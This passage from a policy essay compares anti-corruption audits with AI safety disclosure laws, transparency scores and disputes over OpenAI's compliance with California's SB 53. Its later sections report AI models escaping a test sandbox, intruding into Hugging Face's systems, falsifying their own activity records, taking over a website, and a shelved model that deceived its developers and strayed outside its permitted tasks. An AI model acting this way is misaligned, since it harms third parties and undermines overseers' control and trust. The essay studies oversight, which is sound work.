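The effect in Brazil looks much smaller than in Indonesia partly because the comparison is different. Olken compared villages facing a certain audit with villages that had a 4 percent chance of one. In Brazil, officials in every town in the comparison knew about the lottery and might already have been stealing less because of it. Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to Olken's, in which the federal government told 120 Brazilian towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised the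 risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20 percent.

Avis and colleagues attribute the lasting fall in corruption mainly to mayors' fear of the law. After an audit, a town was about 20 percent more likely to see a police crackdown on corruption or a mayor convicted, and the increase was concentrated in towns with a judicial district. Using a mathematical model of how mayors and voters behave, they attribute 72 percent of the fall to the legal consequences mayors expected, and little to elections or better candidates. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but the court records support the general explanation.

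Other studies suggest that audits have limits. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, examined the same Brazilian audits and found only one short-run improvement, in management practices, and only in very corrupt towns. This is surprising because corrupt civil servants could also face severe penalties. In Puerto Rico, according to Avis and colleagues, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement faded in later rounds. Unlike Brazilian mayors, Puerto Rican politicians could predict when auditors would come.

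### Audit or publication?

These studies changed different things, so their results help to separate the effect of an audit from the effect of publishing it.

| Study | What differed between the groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olken, audits | A certain audit, with results read out at a village meeting | Missing money down about 8 points, from 27.7 percent |
| Olken, invitations | More citizens at meetings about the project's own accounts | Down 1.5 to 3 points, not significant |
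| Ferraz and Finan | Audit results released before or after an election | Two violations cut the chance of re-election by 7 points, or by 11 with local radio |
| Avis and colleagues, same town | An earlier audit, which the government also published | 7.9 percent less corruption |
| Avis and colleagues, neighbouring town | One more neighbour with an audit | 7.5 percent less corruption where there was AM radio, no effect without local media |

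None of these studies included places where auditors kept their findings secret, so researchers can't separate the effect of auditing from the effect of publicity. The Indonesian audits included publicity from the start. Because villagers would hear the findings and prosecutions were rare, officials may have feared their neighbours' reaction more than prosecution. The effect was largest where the village head faced re-election within two years, and only about 6 percent of the money was missing in those villages.

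However, the threat of an audit was enough to change officials' behaviour before almost anyone had heard a finding. The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had an early audit did no better than the rest. In Brazil, prosecutors received the reports directly and could have used them even if they had not been published. But mayors learned from a neighbour's audit only where there was a radio or television station to report it. Auditors were probably the main deterrent to theft in the places where they worked, while the media spread the warning to towns the auditors had not visited.

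There is less evidence that publication works without an independent check. The Indonesian invitations come closest to testing this, because villagers heard the project leaders' own account of their spending. The invitations had a small and uncertain effect on total missing spending. Uganda's school grants are a partial exception, because each head teacher could check the published amount against what the school received.

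When the 3ie team mapped the evidence on mining, oil and gas in 2019, it found no rigorous study of third-party audits in those industries, and the results from Indonesia and Brazil may not carry over. An engineer with a shovel can estimate how much rock is in a road, but an auditor checking whether an oil company has inflated its costs needs access to private contracts, and may have to argue about the fair price of equipment the company bought from its own subsidiary. The sums are also large enough to make bribing an auditor worthwhile. Brazil reduced that risk by hiring auditors through competitive exams, paying them well and sending them in teams.

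But the Brazilian programme's design would suit mining quite well. A government with a few hundred mines could choose some by lottery each year, measure their output and check their costs, then publish half the results immediately and the rest a year later. Comparing royalties across the mines would show how much revenue the audits brought in and how much publication added.

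## What do AI developers have to publish, and what do they publish?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report on the risks of each new model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028. These laws list the subjects a developer must cover, but the developer decides most of what it promises. Researchers who scored the published documents found that many promises were vague and companies differed widely in how much they revealed.

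### Four kinds of document

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 to show how well a model worked for different groups of people. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates by age and gender, so a buyer could check whether the program failed more often on some faces than on others.

A system card covers more, particularly a model's dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, describes how Anthropic examined whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions.

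Suppose novices with a search engine complete 25 percent of the steps in a test plan, and novices who also have the model complete 40 percent. The model has made them 1.6 times as successful, but someone still has to decide whether that is dangerous. OpenAI concluded that, without added safeguards, one of its products was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A system card therefore contains the company's judgement as well as its measurements.

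A frontier safety framework sets out in advance how the company will make that judgement. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, after METR proposed the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one.

Most frameworks link a dangerous ability to a safeguard. In the version that METR examined, one of Anthropic's thresholds required stronger protection for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. OpenAI had a similar threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline was a world without generative AI. The choice of baseline matters because a new model may add little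 to what older chatbots already offer and still add a great deal to what people could do in 2021.

METR found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards against misuse and eleven described protection against model theft. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

A system card accompanies one release, whereas a risk report can cover several models, including some that only the company's staff use. Its argument about how much danger they pose can take the three forms that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list for safety cases:

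- the model is not capable of causing the harm;
- it might be capable, but the safeguards would stop it;
- it is unlikely to try.

The first is the easiest to support with tests, and it gets weaker as models improve.

### What California requires

SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later modifications, so a model that took 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train and 0.3 × 10²⁶ to fine-tune counts. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The text of the law is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation.

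The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

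| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed every year; changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Release report: uses, restrictions, languages, contact details | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Release report: summaries of risk assessments and results, and the part outside evaluators played | Large developers | By the same release | The public |
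| Summary of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State officials |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | State officials |

A system card or model card can serve as the release report, so a company that already published good cards may have little to add. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety if published, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

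The last two documents in the table go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, has a portal where developers can file both and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. California's public records law does not apply to these filings. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents, with combined figures and no company names.

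The summaries of internal risk matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. Late changes to the bill moved these assessments out of public view, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to a death, an injury or a catastrophe. But if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

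If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

SB 53's strictest requirement is that large developers follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and also for missing documents, unreported incidents, and materially false statements, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers must also publish release reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

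The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and nobody has to approve a framework or a release. A promise to run a particular biology test before every release is easy to enforce, but a promise to consider a pause "as appropriate" is nearly impossible to break. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A cautious company lawyer therefore has a reason to promise less, though the company would have to publish and justify any material weakening of an existing framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is also small, at 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

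### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires nearly the same framework and release report. The text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's in some details. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and the developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and whom officials can contact, and pay a share of the cost of the office that administers the law.

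Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors with a financial interest in the company and forbids payment that depends on the result. The company must give auditors access to unredacted documents, but it can make them read the documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditors check whether the company has substantially complied with the law's publication rules, including the duty to follow its own framework, and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

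Illinois must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed ownership statements, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). This is a small but useful improvement on Europe's payment-disclosure laws, under which nobody keeps a list of the companies that have to report. Readers can use the Illinois list to find developers that should have a framework on their websites but don't.

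The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it lets the authorities designate smaller models. A developer can show that it meets the Act's requirements by signing a code of practice. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington research centre CSIS, the European rules also cover a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

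Signatories to the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, whereas California lets a developer describe whatever thresholds it uses. Signatories also send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may see more than the public does.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025 |
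| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Company must describe its use of outsiders | Same | Yearly audit | Not mandatory under the AI Act |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Fines under the AI Act, not the code |

New York and California considered requiring outside checks but dropped the idea. CSIS reports that New York's original bill included this requirement but opponents got it removed, and that California legislators added a similar clause in July 2025 but removed it from the final text.

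The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered that a task force be set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and in August 2026 KPMG considered it unclear whether the task force would target these three. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law by September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). All three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, if any exist.

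The federal government also receives some information that does not become public. CSIS reports that five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to let a federal testing centre evaluate their models before release.

### How much do developers reveal?

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers more than these laws do. It scores companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose, on subjects such as training data, the model itself and its effects after release. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 (the project's website gives 41).

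The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators, but the 2025 revision made several of them harder to satisfy. The 2025 edition also added four companies, which averaged 21.5 points: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine companies, all of which were in the 2024 edition, averaged about 48 to 50 points in 2025. The newcomers therefore account for roughly half of the fall in the average from 58.

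The other half combines harder indicators, the departure of some companies scored in 2024, and any real decline in openness. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower than the year before. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the other four lost fewer than ten each. All the companies were scored on the same new indicators, so the uneven losses suggest that some became less open, or that their earlier disclosures happened to match the old indicators better.

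The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report on their own practices also fell, from 74 percent of those contacted in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. These reports could include information the companies had never published. The researchers collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, and a company that does not prepare a report may lose points for facts it would have disclosed in one. Part of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 may have come from more companies volunteering information.

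The differences between companies are easier to interpret, because each edition scores them all on the same indicators. In 2025 IBM scored 95, and Stanford CRFM found that IBM and Writer were the only returning companies to improve. Six developers, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Companies also still disclosed little about their training data. Neither omission would violate SB 53, which does not require developers to disclose a model's size or training data.

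A high score does not mean a company's models are safe. A developer of modest models that pose little catastrophic risk can score well by describing its data fully, while a company with far more dangerous models may publish hundreds of pages on safety testing and lose points elsewhere.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI assessed safety more directly in December 2025. They used 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the same twelve frameworks that METR had described. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

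They also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion, which was 54 percent. Suppose one company scores 60 percent for naming an executive responsible for risk and zero for its testing plan, while another scores zero and 40 percent. They average 30 and 20 percent, but a company that copied the better part of each would average 50 percent.

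| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The last row has the widest gap, probably because companies can borrow rules about executives, boards and auditors from other industries. Few had done so. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer. Methods for analysing risk are harder to borrow, since there is no agreed way to estimate the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe.

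No company scored above 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure severity. Most had no real process for finding dangers outside the categories they already tested. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules.

These results look worse than METR's because METR recorded only whether a framework contained an element. A company that promises to halt a release if its safeguards are inadequate has set a condition, but may not have said who decides or what counts as inadequate.

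The low scores are also partly due to the benchmark. Aviation and nuclear safety developed over decades, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry may naturally fall short. SaferAI researchers helped design the criteria, and scoring required judgement, but the team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

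### Voluntary reports to the G7

In February 2025, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process began a reporting scheme, run by the OECD, that uses a common questionnaire instead of leaving each company to design its own document. Organisations answer 39 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, counted 19 reports in the first batch, published in May 2025, and 24 by late November. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States.

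The questionnaire did not produce comparable reports. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as businesses that use it. This flexibility let telecoms operators and firms with fewer than ten employees take part in the same scheme, but a customer choosing between two suppliers would often find that their reports covered different things.

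Bogen and colleagues also found that it was unclear who was supposed to read the reports, which made it hard to explain how they would make AI safer, a problem the EITI also had after two decades. Participants did say that answering the questions helped their organisations by making different teams compare what they were doing. Bogen and colleagues recommended defining the intended readers more clearly and finding better ways to verify the answers.

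### AI risks at the world's largest companies

Most companies that use AI don't build frontier models, so SB 53 and its counterparts don't apply to them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what such companies publish voluntarily or in their annual reports in *Unmitigated?*. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, and searched 539 public documents for statements acknowledging any of 24 AI risks. A language model made the initial classifications, and people checked every one.

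Thirty-two of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among the top 1,000, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none, with a margin of error from 54 to 70 percent. Excluding the top 100 raises the estimate to about 65 percent.

Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and harm to the value of human creative work. Almost no company mentioned the risk of developers racing each other at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated it among the most severe. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend.

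That last comparison involves few companies, since 15 percent would be two out of 13 or three out of 20. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares when Saeri and colleagues drew the sample in December 2025. Both discuss misalignment at length in their own publications. The study is therefore better evidence about banks, retailers and manufacturers than about the developers that SB 53 covers.

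A company may acknowledge a risk without acting on it, or manage a risk well without mentioning it. Saeri and colleagues may also have missed some disclosures, because only 16 of the 178 companies they invited to correct errors or send missing documents replied. But any document they missed would have to be hard to find on the company's website, so a customer or investor would probably have missed it too.

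## Has disclosure changed what AI developers do?

Hardly anyone has measured whether publishing safety documents changes how AI developers build, test or release their models. There seems to be only one controlled study, and it counted downloads, which are a poor measure of safety. The other evidence is a handful of cases from 2025 and 2026, most of them about OpenAI. Criticism led some companies to publish more, and critics could hold OpenAI to the rules it had published. OpenAI also changed its conduct after its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. But California's disclosure law did not reveal that incident, and OpenAI had other strong reasons to act.

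### A trial of model cards

*What's documented in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in October 2022. It found that 32,111 of them, or 43 percent, had a model card. About three quarters of the cards described how the developer trained the model. Only 17 percent of the cards had a section on the model's limitations and 15 percent had one on its evaluation, and both shares were falling.

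The team then ran a trial on 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded but had no card, or one of at most 100 words. One of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a card of about 600 words for each. The team uploaded 26 of these cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. It compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, both for these models and for 92 similar models that it left alone.

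| | Change in downloads, models given a card | Change in downloads, models left alone |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, 26 models | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second batch, 16 models | +29.0% | No significant change |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and it should have reduced downloads of the other models too. Chance may better explain the rise in the second batch. If 14 of the 16 models had stayed level and two had tripled their downloads for unrelated reasons, the average rise would have been 25 percent. The 29 percent estimate also has a wide margin of error, from about 11 to 47 percent. Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomised studies.

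Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that anyone was safer. A clear card may lead one user to download a suitable model and another to reject an unsuitable one, and both could be good outcomes. The trial also could not test whether writing a card changes a developer's conduct, because the developers did not write the cards. To test that, researchers would have to ask randomly chosen developers to publish, for example, their models' error rates for different groups of people, and then check whether the next versions made fewer errors.

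### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 three leading companies released important models without publishing a system or model card at the time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later, after safety researchers complained. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card on 20 August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for not having one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said the model did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model.

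The criticism probably sped up the first two cards, but it is hard to say by how much. Google had called its model experimental and said that a card would come later, so its card might have appeared without any criticism. xAI had made no such promise about Grok 4, so the evidence that criticism had an effect is stronger there. Both models were already in use when their cards came out, so the cards could not have affected the decisions to release them.

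By 2025 the leading AI developers usually chose to publish a model card with a new model, so researchers noticed and criticized OpenAI when it released GPT-4.1 without one. OpenAI replied that the practice did not apply to GPT-4.1, and nobody could refute this because no rule defined which models needed a card.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the day they release a model. OpenAI's main models of 2026 have had system cards, but so did most of its major models before the law. Criticism has since shifted from missing cards to omissions in the cards.

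### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own rules

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are under its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that the framework called for extra safeguards at the "high" level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Midas said OpenAI had released the model without them.

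OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Midas pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of independent work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

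OpenAI either clarified an unclear rule or, if the rule was already clear, weakened it in the document it used to justify the release, without revising the framework. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. Only a court or the Attorney General could say which happened, and a spokesperson for the Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

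Midas's second complaint, in September, is easier to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to satisfy SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model. It would assign each model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, with stronger safeguards for higher tiers. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentioned the tiers.

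OpenAI had assessed these models under the older Preparedness Framework instead. It rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. But according to Midas, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the legal requirements. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally, but it did not include them in the system cards, where a summary of the assessments would normally appear.

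Without the published frameworks, Midas would have had no rule to check OpenAI's conduct against. But OpenAI defended each release and did not withdraw a model, and the law gives it little financial reason to withdraw one. Suppose a week spent assessing a model for loss of control costs a company $7 million in sales. Skipping the assessment could cost it at most $1 million, and only if the Attorney General sued and won. A company that weighed only the fine against the lost sales would skip the assessment. Bad publicity, investigations and customers' loss of confidence could do it more harm, but these depend on people outside the company paying attention.

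### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's internal systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without help and published an account on 16 July. Days after the attack ended, OpenAI connected it with its own tests and then said so publicly.

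| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its account of the intrusion |
| Days later | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 3 August | Hugging Face's chief executive calls for AI companies to have to disclose such attacks |
| 4 August | A group of state attorneys general writes to OpenAI |
| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that OpenAI did not have to report the incident |
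| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| End of September | The California Attorney General serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The state's emergency office, which receives reports under SB 53, said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe, and this one did none of these. KQED also says the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

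The second reason is less clear than the first. The exclusion covers a model deceiving its developer only if the company designed the test to provoke deception. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill, and outside investigators reported that the models had falsified some of their own activity records. A stricter official could have treated this as deception that the exclusion doesn't cover, although the state would also have had to show that it clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

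A report to the state might not have informed the public any sooner, because developers have 15 days to file and the emergency office keeps the reports confidential. The public learned about the incident because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it and had no reason to stay quiet. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, SB 53 would not have obliged OpenAI to tell anybody. Mission Local mentions an earlier incident, in May, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. That incident became public only when Reuters reported it months later.

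Within days of the disclosure, Anthropic and Meta revealed similar incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. They may have searched their records after reading about Hugging Face, or they may have already known about the incidents and decided it was now safer to admit them. Either way, publicity about one company brought out facts about others. The EITI's early campaigners hoped for the same effect when they asked all oil companies to publish together.

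### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI changed its conduct considerably over the next few weeks. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also strengthened the security of its tests, which the company said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

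OpenAI would probably have made some of these changes without any publicity. Its models had attacked Hugging Face, and both Hugging Face and the FBI knew. Any careful management would want to prevent a second attack that might bring a lawsuit or criminal charges. But OpenAI apparently did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), so it might not have known that its controls were failing if nobody had told it.

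Public attention added pressure that a private warning could not have brought. In August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and attorneys general from other states sent a letter criticising OpenAI for not confirming that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama began its own investigation later that month. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had investors to reassure. Publicity could explain the timing of the pause, but so could the new findings that OpenAI's own investigation was producing in the same weeks.

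OpenAI also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It proposed requiring developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and requiring stronger security throughout development. The company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Governor Newsom signed it. It made the request with only days left in the legislative session, and did not say whether it would monitor its models this way if the change failed.

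The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but its wording seems to leave out attacks that stay inside a developer's own network. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's agents compromised the company's internal systems in one such attack. Regulators would surely also want to know about a model that can defeat its own developer's controls, even if it affects nobody else.

Some observers saw self-interest in the request. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new duties would cost smaller developers more and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had made the same argument about small companies in 2025 when it asked for fewer state rules. A rule can still be good even if a company wants it partly because it hurts competitors. Rauter's results from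 the oil industry suggest that a company that has to disclose has good reason to want its competitors covered too.

### California's lawsuit

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and wider monitoring of whether AI companies obey state law. The office sued OpenAI in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had for weeks missed or ignored signs that the models had left the test environment. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

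The suit relies on California's laws against public nuisances and unfair competition, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still come into the case. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order against such risky testing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

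The complaint disclosed that OpenAI had admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, which no published document had revealed. The complaint's opening account doesn't specify how serious most of these cases were, and some may have been trivial. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of every incident it knew about and of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. The Attorney General therefore used legal powers to learn more than the public had, but still had to go to court to ask for the rest.

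If the state wins, a developer will have been penalized for overstating its precautions. Published assurances would then carry some legal risk, and companies might take more care to make them true. They might also publish fewer or vaguer ones. SB 53 requires large developers to publish something, but they could still replace specific promises with general ones.

### Do binding promises become weaker?

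SB 53 requires developers to follow rules they write themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less, and there is some evidence that they have done so. According to KQED, the AI Safety Index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which rates nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers.

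That is what one would expect if legal duties discouraged promises, but competition could have had the same effect. OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, months before SB 53 passed, by saying it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. All four companies are large enough for SB 53 to cover, so a researcher would need to know whether smaller developers, those below the $500 million revenue limit whose frameworks are not binding in California, weakened theirs as much. Few of them have a framework, so the comparison may never be possible.

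OpenAI's conduct after the law took effect fits the worry only in part. In February, it interpreted its framework narrowly in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. But in May, it added a promise to assess loss of control, which Midas says the older framework lacked. If Midas is right, OpenAI promised more and then failed to do it, which would be an enforcement problem that stricter rules for a framework's contents would not fix.

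A $1 million fine that nobody has yet had to pay gives a company little reason to weaken its promises. Higher fines would give developers more reason to follow their frameworks, but also more reason to weaken them. A legislature could limit this weakening by setting some of the promises itself, as the European code of practice does by making companies define measurable levels of risk.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

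OpenAI has also gone further than its published rules seemed to require. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

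The prospect of disclosure could have played a part, as it did when American manufacturers cut their pollution before anyone published the figures. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have required OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments the same day. Journalists and campaigners who had just spent two months reading about Hugging Face would have searched it for signs of deception. The Midas Project had published its complaint about missing assessments two weeks earlier.

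Other explanations work just as well. Business customers would not want a model that strays outside its permitted tasks, regardless of what was in its system card. OpenAI was under investigation in at least two states, and another incident could have been ruinous. The company had also recently experienced what badly controlled models could do. Jain gave the test results as the reason, and nobody outside the company can tell whether expecting to publish them affected how strictly it interpreted them.

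A researcher could test this by checking whether OpenAI used the same standards for models it never planned to release. SB 53 requires only confidential reports to the state about the risks of internal use, so the company would not have to publish a summary of them. If it restricted such models just as strictly, the system card probably had little to do with the decision. If it restricted them less, either the expected publicity or the greater danger of a public release could explain the difference, and the researcher would have to separate the two.

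The public learned about this decision from the press, because the law does not require a public report on an unreleased model. System cards therefore tend to cover models that passed a company's tests or that the company was willing to defend. Someone who reads only the cards cannot count how often safety tests stop a release, which is one of the most useful signs of whether a developer takes its tests seriously.

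### Evidence for later laws

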